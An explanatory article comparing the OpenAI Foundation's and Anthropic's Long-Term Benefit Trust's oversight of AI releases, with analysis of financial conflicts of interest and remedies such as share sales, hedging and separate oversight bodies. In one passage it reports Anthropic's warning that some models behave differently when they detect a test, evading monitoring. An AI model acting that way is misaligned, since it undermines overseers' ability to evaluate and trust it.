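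The rules for overriding the trust have changed and have never been very clear. An earlier charter allowed the trust's shares to be changed in several ways, one of which required 85 percent of the general voting power, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that an unspecified supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, a power they called a "kill switch". By October the charter required the trust's consent to convert its Class T stock, so loops concluded that any way around the trustees must be in the trust agreement.

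The charter is public, and the registration statement describes the trust's main powers. When loops wrote on 7 October, the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust can elect were still private. Loops expected that the public offering might lead Anthropic to publish both.

These overrides weaken the trust's independence because people with large financial stakes in Anthropic can limit or remove a body with no financial stake. Trustees who want to keep their powers have a reason not to provoke the founders and employees too often. The Gujarat auditors were in a similar position with the factories they audited. OpenAI's shareholders have no comparable way to end the Foundation's control.

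Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's arrangement is safer for investors, and Fortune (2026) summarizes their paper as saying that Anthropic has the better model. But Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that a kill switch makes trustees more likely to do too little for the mission, so an investor and a member of the public could reasonably disagree about which company has the better overseer.

### The directors' own shares

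The promise that trustees hold no equity does not apply to the company's directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei both sit on the board, and each founder owns about 240 million shares. Each founder's stake was worth about $21 billion at the 20 November closing price of $88.91. A 1 percent fall in the share price would cost each of them more than $200 million and the trust nothing.

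Listed companies commonly pay outside directors partly in shares, so the directors the trust elects may also own Anthropic shares. The trust's independence would then protect the choice of directors, but those directors would still have a personal interest in the share price when they voted on a model release.

### How do the two overseers compare?

| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
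|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | 26% of OpenAI in October 2025 (about 22% after later funding rounds), plus the warrant | None |
| Power to halt a release | Yes, through the SSC | No published power |
| Power over the company's directors | Appoints all of them and can remove them | Elects three of seven freely, and a fourth with consent |
| Rule for the company's directors on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance the mission with other interests, including shareholders' |
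| People who serve on both boards | Nine of eleven Foundation directors | None of the current trustees |
| Access to information | Two observers at company board meetings | Advance notice of certain actions |
| Budget | Its own wealth, plus staff and resources from the company | No income from its share |
| Who can remove or overrule it | The attorneys general, through the courts | Founders and employees together |
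| Public accountability | Supervision by two states, tax filings, an annual report on its mission | No public filings by the trust itself, though the company must report to investors |

The trust's budget matters because its share earns nothing. If the trustees want to hire experts to check a model, Anthropic would most likely have to pay them. The OpenAI Foundation could easily afford its own experts.

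Fried and Reiter describe the trust as a noncharitable purpose trust, which pursues a purpose but is not legally a charity. State attorneys general therefore don't supervise it as they do the OpenAI Foundation. But Anthropic must now make regular disclosures as a listed company. Gadinis expects investors' questions to bring out more information, though investors will ask mainly to find out what the shares are worth.

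Even good access might not tell the trustees enough, because trustees without shares still depend on what the company manages to find out. Gadinis (2026) considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's governance. He points to the company's warnings that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models and that some models behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic also warns that it may lose sight of parts of its own work as its AI model Claude writes most of its code.

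### Does the rule matter more than the stake?

The mission-only rule binds OpenAI Group's directors on safety matters, while Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' interests with the public's. Fried and Reiter point out that Anthropic does not say how much weight each should get. The trust's purposes also include shareholders' financial interests.

In the earlier example of a delayed product, the mission alone justified the delay if it cut the risk of disaster by 0.05 percentage points. A trustee with no shares who thinks it fair to treat each dollar shareholders lose as seriously as $10 of harm to the public would require a cut of 0.46 points. The OpenAI director who counted each dollar the endowment lost as an extra $10 of harm required only 0.18 points. The trustee's threshold is higher because the trustee weighs every shareholder's losses this way, while the director gives extra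 weight only to the Foundation's part of them, which the example put at 26 percent.

These weights are invented, and Anthropic's directors are free to give the public much more weight. But the example shows how an overseer without shares who tries to be fair to investors can be less cautious than an overseer with shares who follows a stricter rule.

Anthropic's trustees also don't run the company they oversee. The experiments with agents on fixed fees suggest that this separation matters. If the trustees turn out to be stricter than OpenAI's directors, the separate boards might be the reason, so it would be a mistake to attribute the difference entirely to the trustees' lack of shares.

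Fried and Reiter identify another advantage of having no stake. OpenAI Group directors who also sit on the Foundation's board can direct the Foundation's money to causes they favor, so they lose influence if its endowment shrinks. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable endowment to protect.

### The trust's record so far

Nobody has publicly reported the trust blocking something Anthropic's managers wanted. The trust may have persuaded them in private, or they may have avoided proposing anything the trustees would oppose. By contrast, Zico Kolter has testified to two formal delays at OpenAI.

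One apparent test came in February 2026, when Anthropic loosened its safety policy. Its practice had been to pause work on a model that might be dangerous. It would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter quote. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, did not hold it to its original commitment, and there is no public sign that they objected. They may have had a good reason to agree, because a pause protects few people if a rival already offers an equally dangerous model.

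In a letter in the registration statement, Anthropic's founders write that the company also withheld its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". They do not appear to have needed an order from the trust. If their account is right, they chose caution despite each having about $21 billion in the company.

But that choice may also have served their financial interests. Gadinis argues that Anthropic's business depends on banks, insurers and drugmakers trusting its models, so a dangerous release could have driven away its best customers. The founders also had a reason to describe the decision favorably, since they were writing to investors. Mowshowitz, however, reads the rest of the filing as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

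### Empty seats

The trust was slow to use one of its clearest powers, electing directors. Jay Kreps, a director it had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to loops. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. The charter then let the chief executive break a tie if he had no conflict of interest, so for about five months the trust's directors could have lost any vote that divided the board between these two groups. It isn't known whether such a vote took place.

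The trust itself has also had empty seats. Only three of its five seats were filled in January 2026, and Bernanke's appointment in July made it four. In August Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Stubbs filled one of the two open seats in October, and the other was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

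Finding good trustees takes time, especially when candidates must own no shares in one of the world's most valuable companies. The OpenAI Foundation also took almost eleven months to appoint a second director who serves only on its own board. California and Delaware had given OpenAI a year to do so. These delays probably have more to do with how closely anyone enforces a deadline than with financial stakes.

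### Can trustees be independent without owning shares?

Cuéllar had been a trustee for about seven months when he took his job at Anthropic. Nothing suggests he planned the move while he was a trustee. But executives at AI companies usually receive equity, and a trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with management. A rule against owning shares cannot remove that incentive unless it also restricts what trustees do after they leave.

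Stubbs's connection came through Harvard, where, as an adviser on AI, he helped the university secure access to leading models, including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). This is a weak tie, and a customer may care more than an investor about a product's reliability. But Stubbs still serves on a Harvard committee on generative AI, so he might hesitate to delay a useful model.

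Trustees may also worry about the company's survival. According to Zinner, Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. A long halt that cut sales would make those bills harder to pay. Several suppliers that own shares also have contractual rights over Anthropic's financing, though Zinner cautions that there is no evidence they have used these rights to pressure the company. Still, a trustee who believes the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading AI companies could feel much the same pressure as a shareholder.

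The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita made a broader version of this argument about OpenAI in 2023. Fried and Reiter quote his claim that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", which he based on AI companies' need for so much cash from investors. Anthropic's public offering makes his argument especially relevant, though it also raised cash that could help the company survive a delay.

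Anthropic argues that the trust fills a gap in the law. A public benefit corporation may consider the public's interests, but its directors are not directly accountable to the public. The trust makes some directors answer to people who don't profit from the company. This is a good reason to prefer the trust to a board chosen entirely by investors, but it does not show that the trustees will recognize a danger or act on it.

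Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz is more concerned about their expertise, and says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Unlike Christiano, none of the four current trustees made their name in AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation has Christiano and Kolter on its safety committee, so it may have better technical judgment despite its shares.

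### The charities that Anthropic's shares could create

In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholder approval. Lichtenberg puts this at 846.8 million shares, which were worth about $75 billion at the 20 November closing price. Each of the seven founders has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity. Together, these pledges were worth about $120 billion at the same price.

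EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the fund and earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20 percent of the company's shares to public benefit. Those shares would be worth about $300 billion, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation's stake. The fund and the founders' pledges make up about two-thirds of the total, so other pledges must account for the rest.

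The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that this structure allows both donations to nonprofits and direct payments to people, such as workers whom AI has harmed. In the same document, Anthropic promises not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. As of 21 October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund.

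Anthropic's board may give the fund another 2 percent of the company's shares for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the value rose 50 percent above the baseline, the fund's stake could grow from 5 to 7 percent and more than double in value. Like the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, this gives the fund an extra reason to want the company to grow. But the board can decide not to add the shares, and the fund has no say over Anthropic's safety decisions.

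Charities that receive this money could become dependent on Anthropic in different ways. If the fund pays them every year, they will rely on those payments continuing, much as Mozilla depends on Google renewing its payments. If a founder gives them shares outright, nobody can take the money back, but their budgets will rise and fall with the share price until they sell.

Suppose a charity that tests AI models receives $1 billion in Anthropic shares. If it publishes a report that lowers the price by 5 percent, it loses $50 million. It could avoid that loss by selling the shares as soon as it receives them, which should be fairly easy now that they trade on an exchange.

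These charities would not have the OpenAI Foundation's conflict over releases, because they could not order Anthropic to do anything. The fund's shares have no votes on general matters, and all the ordinary shares together have only 49.9 percent of the votes. But if much of the money for AI safety research comes from Anthropic's shares, fewer outside researchers and watchdogs may want to publish findings that would hurt the company.

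The founders would keep control however many shares they gave away, because the Class F share's votes don't depend on how much of the company they own. After giving away 80 percent, each would still have shares worth about $4 billion. They would also have a new conflict of interest, much like that of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, because holding back a profitable model would leave less money for causes they had promised to support.

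## Which changes would separate safety decisions from the Foundation's wealth?

The cleanest separation would be for one organization to own the OpenAI Foundation's shares and another to hold the power to halt a release. Selling the shares would also reduce the conflict of interest, but more slowly. Most of the changes campaigners have asked for would make the Safety and Security Committee better informed and easier to check, but a halt would still cost the Foundation just as much.

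### Selling shares on a fixed schedule

The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the coalition EyesOnOpenAI was preparing in early 2026 to press the Foundation to diversify. The coalition worried that the Foundation would lose its money if the AI boom ended. Selling equity to diversify would also reduce the Foundation's conflict of interest over safety.

As an illustration, suppose the Foundation sold a tenth of its original shares every year for eight years and kept the last fifth. The table below holds the share price at its October 2025 level. Its last column shows how much a delay costing 5 percent of the company's value must reduce the risk of disaster before the director from the earlier example supports it. This director counts each dollar the endowment loses as an extra $100 of harm. Under the mission, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points is enough to justify the delay.

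| Years of selling | Shares left | Value | Loss from a 5% fall | Risk reduction the director requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 80% | $104 billion | $5.2 billion | 0.90 points |
| 4 | 60% | $78 billion | $3.9 billion | 0.72 points |
| 6 | 40% | $52 billion | $2.6 billion | 0.52 points |
| 8 | 20% | $26 billion | $1.3 billion | 0.29 points |

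After eight years, the director would still ask for about six times the risk reduction that the mission requires, down from more than twenty times at the start.

The loss in dollars could stay high if the share price rose. If the price grew about 22 percent a year, the last fifth of the shares would be worth as much after eight years as the whole stake was at the start. A 5 percent fall in the price would again cost the Foundation $6.5 billion. But it would have raised about $285 billion from its sales by then, so it could bear the loss much more easily.

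Fixing the schedule in advance stops directors from selling just before they announce a halt, but they could still delay a halt until just after a sale. If the Foundation sold $13 billion of shares on one day each year, waiting until the next day to announce a halt that lowered the price by 5 percent would save it $650 million. If it sold the same amount evenly over the year's roughly 250 trading days, waiting a day would save only about $2.6 million.

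The Foundation's board could adopt such a plan by itself, unless an unpublished agreement restricts its sales. The attorneys general could also press for one, citing the charity's legal duty to diversify. The main cost is the growth the Foundation would miss if OpenAI did well. At the latest valuation, each year's sale would be about $27 billion. That is more than OpenAI itself has been able to raise this autumn, so the plan would probably have to wait for a public offering.

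Selling is therefore a slow remedy. Christiano noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had predicted AI systems might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. If sales began in late 2027, the Foundation would still own at least four-fifths of its shares at the end of those 18 months.

### Cash in place of shares

Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, discussed the case for cash with Wiblin in 2024, when OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control. Wiblin feared the nonprofit would receive only shares it could not sell for years. He argued that money for AI safety would do the most good before AGI arrived, and that waiting until OpenAI was a mature, listed company would be too late. Chan Loui agreed and suggested a mix of cash and shares, or a requirement that the company pay out some cash every year.

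They wanted the charity to be able to make grants in time, but cash would also reduce the conflict of interest. However, OpenAI is short of cash, as Chan Loui recognized. Quartz (2026) put its net loss for 2025 at $38.5 billion, on revenue of about $13 billion. The company would have to raise money from other investors to buy back even a tenth of the Foundation's shares.

Yearly payments would be easier to afford but would put the charity in Mozilla's position. With a fixed debt, the company would find it harder to threaten to withhold the money. Suppose OpenAI took back some of the Foundation's shares and in return promised it $2 billion a year for 20 years, whatever the committee decided. The Foundation would then be a creditor, and a 5 percent fall in the share price would not change what OpenAI owed it.

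Lenders also dislike gambles, because they get no more than the agreed amount if the company does very well and may get nothing if it fails. The warrant creates the opposite incentive. But a company with losses as large as OpenAI's might not be able to pay the agreed amount, and a lender would still fear a halt that threatened the company's survival. The debt is only a theoretical option, and OpenAI would have to agree to it.

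### Why a blind trust would not work

In a blind trust, an owner hands assets to an independent trustee, who can buy and sell without telling the owner. Politicians use blind trusts so they don't know which companies their decisions will help. A blind trust is another logical option for the Foundation, though Not For Private Gain doesn't ask for one in its statements.

The trust would begin with a single asset, and every director would know what it was. A director who voted for a halt would know that the trust was about to lose money, even if someone else legally controlled the shares. Under American ethics rules, a federal official who puts shares in a blind trust still has a conflict of interest over them until the trustee reports selling all or nearly all of them.

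The trustee could sell the shares without telling the directors, but they would probably find out. Once OpenAI goes public, an owner of more than 10 percent must report its trades within days. Even if the directors didn't find out and thought there was an even chance that the trustee had sold everything, they would still expect a halt to cost the Foundation half as much as if it held all the shares.

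A trustee could still help carry out a sale. If the trustee alone decided when to sell and the committee told the trustee nothing about OpenAI's models, nobody could suspect the Foundation of trading on secret safety information. The sale itself would reduce the directors' bias, whether or not they knew it had happened.

### Why hedging is expensive

The Foundation could also keep its shares and hedge them by buying a contract that gains value when the share price falls. A put option, for instance, gives its owner the right to sell a share at a set price. If the Foundation could sell at today's price for the next year, a halt during that year would cost it nothing.

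Under the Black-Scholes formula, a year's protection at today's price would cost roughly 21 percent of the value of the shares, assuming volatility of 60 percent and an interest rate of 4 percent. For a stake of $270 billion, that is about $57 billion a year. Protection that began only after a fall of 20 percent would cost about half as much, but it would not cover a typical halt.

A bank could instead agree now to buy the shares later at a set price. The Foundation would pay no large fee, but it would give up any gains, much as if it had sold the shares. The bank would normally protect itself by selling borrowed OpenAI shares, which is hardly possible before a public offering. Whichever contract the Foundation used, it would have to cover no more shares than it owned, or its directors would have a financial reason to order unnecessary halts.

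### Ending or exchanging the warrant

A plan that dealt only with the ordinary shares would leave the Foundation with a much stronger relative preference for risk. The table uses the earlier choice between a certain tenfold rise in the share price and a gamble with even odds of an eighteenfold rise or a total loss, along with the same guess about the warrant's size.

| For each original share | Cautious plan | Gamble |
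|---|---|---|
| Foundation keeps all its shares | 10 | 10.6 |
| Foundation has sold four-fifths of them | 2 | 3.4 |

Measured only by the Foundation's remaining stake in OpenAI, the gamble would be worth 6 percent more than the cautious plan before the sales and 70 percent more after them.

Publishing the warrant's terms, as Not For Private Gain asks, would let outsiders measure the incentive but would not change it. OpenAI Group could remove the incentive by exchanging the warrant for ordinary shares of equal value. The Foundation's tax filing apparently valued the warrant at $26.8 billion, so the Foundation would receive about a fifth more shares than it held at the end of 2025.

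Giving the Foundation more shares would slightly reduce the cost of a halt. On the earlier estimates, a 5 percent fall in the share price at the end of 2025 would have reduced the warrant's value by $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. The same fall would have reduced the value of $26.8 billion of ordinary shares by about $1.3 billion, and the Foundation could sell those shares on the same schedule as its other shares.

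The Foundation could instead give the warrant to a charity with no say over OpenAI, if the unpublished terms allow a transfer. The money would still go to a charitable purpose, and the committee would have no reason to think about the share price in 2040. OpenAI Group and the Foundation would both have to agree to an exchange, and because their boards overlap, it would be hard to know whether the Foundation had received a fair price. The attorneys general could ask for an independent valuation first.

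### Giving the money and the oversight to different organizations

The Foundation could also give its ordinary shares to an independent charity while keeping its Class N stock and the Safety and Security Committee. This could happen much sooner than a sale because it would need no buyers. The new charity would make the grants and decide when to sell the shares, but it would have no power over OpenAI's products. The Foundation would keep only enough money to pay for oversight.

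Several groups have proposed parts of this plan, but each would divide the roles differently:

- More than fifty organizations signed a petition, described in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, that asked California to calculate the value of the nonprofit's assets and have OpenAI transfer that amount to independent nonprofits.
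- EyesOnOpenAI wanted a new nonprofit with a board chosen through a transparent process. According to the magazine Nonprofit Quarterly, that board would also monitor OpenAI's commercial operations and enforce its oversight.
- The consumer group Public Citizen wants to dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets to new charities.

EyesOnOpenAI's plan would end the overlap between the two boards. But if the new nonprofit received OpenAI shares and also oversaw the company, it would have the same conflict of interest as the Foundation until it sold them. Public Citizen's plan would remove the conflict by ending the Foundation's oversight, leaving no overseer unless another body took over the power to halt releases. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, thinks the nonprofit abandoned its mission long ago, so he presumably thinks less would be lost. Chan Loui, by contrast, thought in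 2024 that the nonprofit mattered mainly because of its position inside the company, which money could hardly replace.

The Foundation could instead keep its shares and give the safety powers to a new body that owned no shares, but this would be harder to set up. The Foundation and OpenAI Group would probably need to rewrite the contract behind the committee's approval right, and the attorneys general would have to accept the change. The new body might also end up with less power, as Anthropic's trust has.

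Giving away the ordinary shares would be simpler because the agreements don't limit their transfer. But the California memorandum requires the Foundation to hold its charitable assets in the state for the benefit of Californians, so the new charity would probably have to be there too. The Foundation's directors would have a reason to resist, because they would lose control of one of the world's largest grant budgets. They might still care about the new charity's income, but they would no longer have a duty to protect it.

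Not For Private Gain describes a much worse way the Foundation's stake could shrink. OpenAI has not clarified whether the 5 percent it discussed giving the U.S. government would come from new shares or from existing ones, including the Foundation's. If it came from the Foundation's shares, the Foundation could lose $62.5 billion at the latest valuation while the other investors gave up nothing.

### Changing who makes the decisions

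When the recapitalization closed, Not For Private Gain listed five indicators of whether OpenAI was serious about its mission. None of them would change the Foundation's wealth. The table compares each one with the public record, taken mostly from the group's own September 2026 update.

| Indicator | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Directors on both boards take their separate duties seriously | OpenAI has not explained how they do this |
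| The Foundation appoints an independent director with relevant expertise | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| The Foundation appoints an independent and qualified chief executive | No appointment by September |
| The committee gets full-time staff and outside experts | No public sign of dedicated staff by September |
| OpenAI becomes more open with the public | The warrant's terms and the document defining the committee's powers were still private in September |

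If four of the nine directors who serve on both boards gave up their seats at OpenAI Group, six of the Foundation's eleven directors would serve only the charity. The Foundation's board could arrange this without anyone else's permission. A stricter option is to reserve places on the Safety and Security Committee for people with no seat on the company's board. Either change would reduce any bias toward the company, but the directors would still have to look after the endowment.

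Not For Private Gain argues that Sam Altman should be ineligible to run the Foundation and that its chief executive should understand safety oversight as well as philanthropy. An independent chief executive could hire staff who don't report to OpenAI's managers. But a chief executive who spends most of the week on grants may worry more about the endowment than a part-time director does. The Foundation could avoid this by appointing a separate head of oversight who answers only to the committee.

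Not For Private Gain also calls for OpenAI to publish specific figures for the committee's money, staff and access to technology, so that outsiders can track them from year to year. OpenAI Group employees on loan to the committee may own shares in the company and hope to return to their old jobs.

A fixed budget from a separate fund would solve that problem, much as a central fund paid the auditors in the Gujarat experiment. For $50 million a year, the committee could hire 100 people at an average cost of $500,000 each. If it spent 5 percent of the fund each year, the fund would need $1 billion, less than half a percent of the Foundation's stake at the latest valuation. The Foundation would have to invest this money outside OpenAI so that an expensive halt wouldn't also cut the committee's budget.

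In 2024, Wiblin noted that the nonprofit could trade 1 percent of OpenAI for cash and hire people to defend its interests. He suspected that the company and its investors would not want a charity with both control and a strong staff. The Foundation now has enough money to hire that staff even if they object.

### Pressure from other shareholders

Even if the Foundation sold all its shares, Microsoft, employees and other investors would still lose money from a halt. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that his holdings are worth nearly $30 billion, and Fortune (2026) estimates that they would be worth about $35 billion if the company listed at $1 trillion. If the Foundation kept only a fifth of its shares, they would be worth about $45 billion at that valuation, so Brockman would have almost as much to lose as the Foundation.

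EyesOnOpenAI also suspects that Microsoft has too much influence over who joins the board. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) cites text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives that came out at the Musk trial. The coalition says these messages raise questions about whether Microsoft picked the directors, but it doesn't show that Microsoft did.

Selling the Foundation's shares would not relieve the pressure from employees. In 2023 the directors gave way to employees even though shareholders could not remove them, so even a committee willing to stand firm would need the public to understand why it had ordered a halt.

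### Telling investors about the conflict

EyesOnOpenAI has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make OpenAI fully disclose its governance risks. Bracy and Aguilar argue that the SEC should pause OpenAI's public offering or attach conditions to it until the company does so. They believe OpenAI will be the first company controlled by a charity to go public. They also worry about the SEC's proposal to loosen disclosure rules for the largest offerings.

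Ten state attorneys general made a related request in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports that they focused on Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. They warned that state pension funds would probably have to buy OpenAI shares, because many pooled funds would include the company. If so, the states that supervise the Foundation might also lose some pension money when the Foundation halted a release.

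Fuller disclosure would help investors judge what they were buying, but it would not improve directors' incentives. Suppose OpenAI's shares will be worth $100 if the committee approves a model and $95 if it halts the model. Investors who know nothing about the committee might pay $100 before the decision. Well-informed investors who expect an even chance of a halt would pay $97.50. A halt would surprise them less, but the shares would still be worth $5 more after an approval than after a halt.

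EyesOnOpenAI's requests conflict with each other, because a long pause in the offering would delay the Foundation's diversification. The SEC could reduce that delay by setting clear disclosure conditions early.

Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the committee's contractual rights will survive the offering. This disclosure would be more useful for safety because, without those rights, selling the ordinary shares would leave the Foundation with neither money in OpenAI nor control over it.

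### Written reasons and closer supervision

The committee records that Not For Private Gain recommends would be most useful if they included the members' estimates of the risk, the evidence they had and the alternatives they considered. The committee could write down its estimate of the risk before discussing what a delay would cost, which would make it harder for members to adjust the estimate afterward to suit the answer they preferred.

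Keeping such records would cost little. Members might write more cautiously if they expected the public or a court to read everything, so the committee could send the full version to the attorneys general in confidence and publish a summary later. The records would not remove anyone's financial interest, but after several decisions a supervisor could see whether members demanded stronger evidence to halt expensive models than cheap ones.

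The two states could make this a formal requirement by amending their agreements with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain says the states should not rely only on OpenAI's account of whether it is complying. They could also ask for the right to hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine major safety decisions, a right that California now has only for certain transactions.

In May EyesOnOpenAI petitioned California's attorney general to revisit the 2025 deal. It asked for an independent valuation of the Foundation's assets before OpenAI's public offering and a review of whether the Foundation's governance protects against conflicts of interest. If the valuation showed that the Foundation had received too little, giving it more OpenAI shares would make its conflict of interest worse. Paying the difference to independent charities, as the petition proposed, would avoid that.

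Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI's annual report on its mission to cover how the committee has used its powers, how the company told the committee about safety incidents, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. The group also wants OpenAI to explain how it would keep its charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, another careful project that was close to building AGI first. If keeping the promise halved OpenAI's value, the Foundation would lose more than $130 billion at the latest valuation. Few decisions would set the mission against the endowment so directly. The promise is not in the certificate of incorporation that legally binds the company.

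### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI has mostly defended the present arrangement in general terms. A Foundation spokesperson said in December 2026 that the shares would support the mission of making AI benefit all of humanity, according to TMTPost. Money from selling the shares could do the same, so this argument supports the charity being rich but not staying invested in one company. Taylor's argument that the charity gains when the company succeeds is stronger, because the charity would give up some of those gains by selling. It could still keep a fifth of its shares, as in the example, or fewer.

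OpenAI has also given its critics reason to be wary. During the Musk lawsuit, it subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, for messages about their organizing and funding. The Chronicle reported that OpenAI was looking for ties to Musk and that advocates saw the subpoenas as intimidation. However, the OpenAI Foundation gave $450,000 to PICO California, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, with no unusual limits on its advocacy. PICO planned to stay in the coalition.

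OpenAI's best objection is that separating the boards would fragment governance. People outside the company could misunderstand a model or learn about a problem too late. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened under the present structure, and nobody has shown that the directors who sit on both boards knew about the earlier warning signs. Directors who left the company's board could attend its meetings as observers, as Kolter and Christiano may already do, and a staffed committee could examine the models directly.
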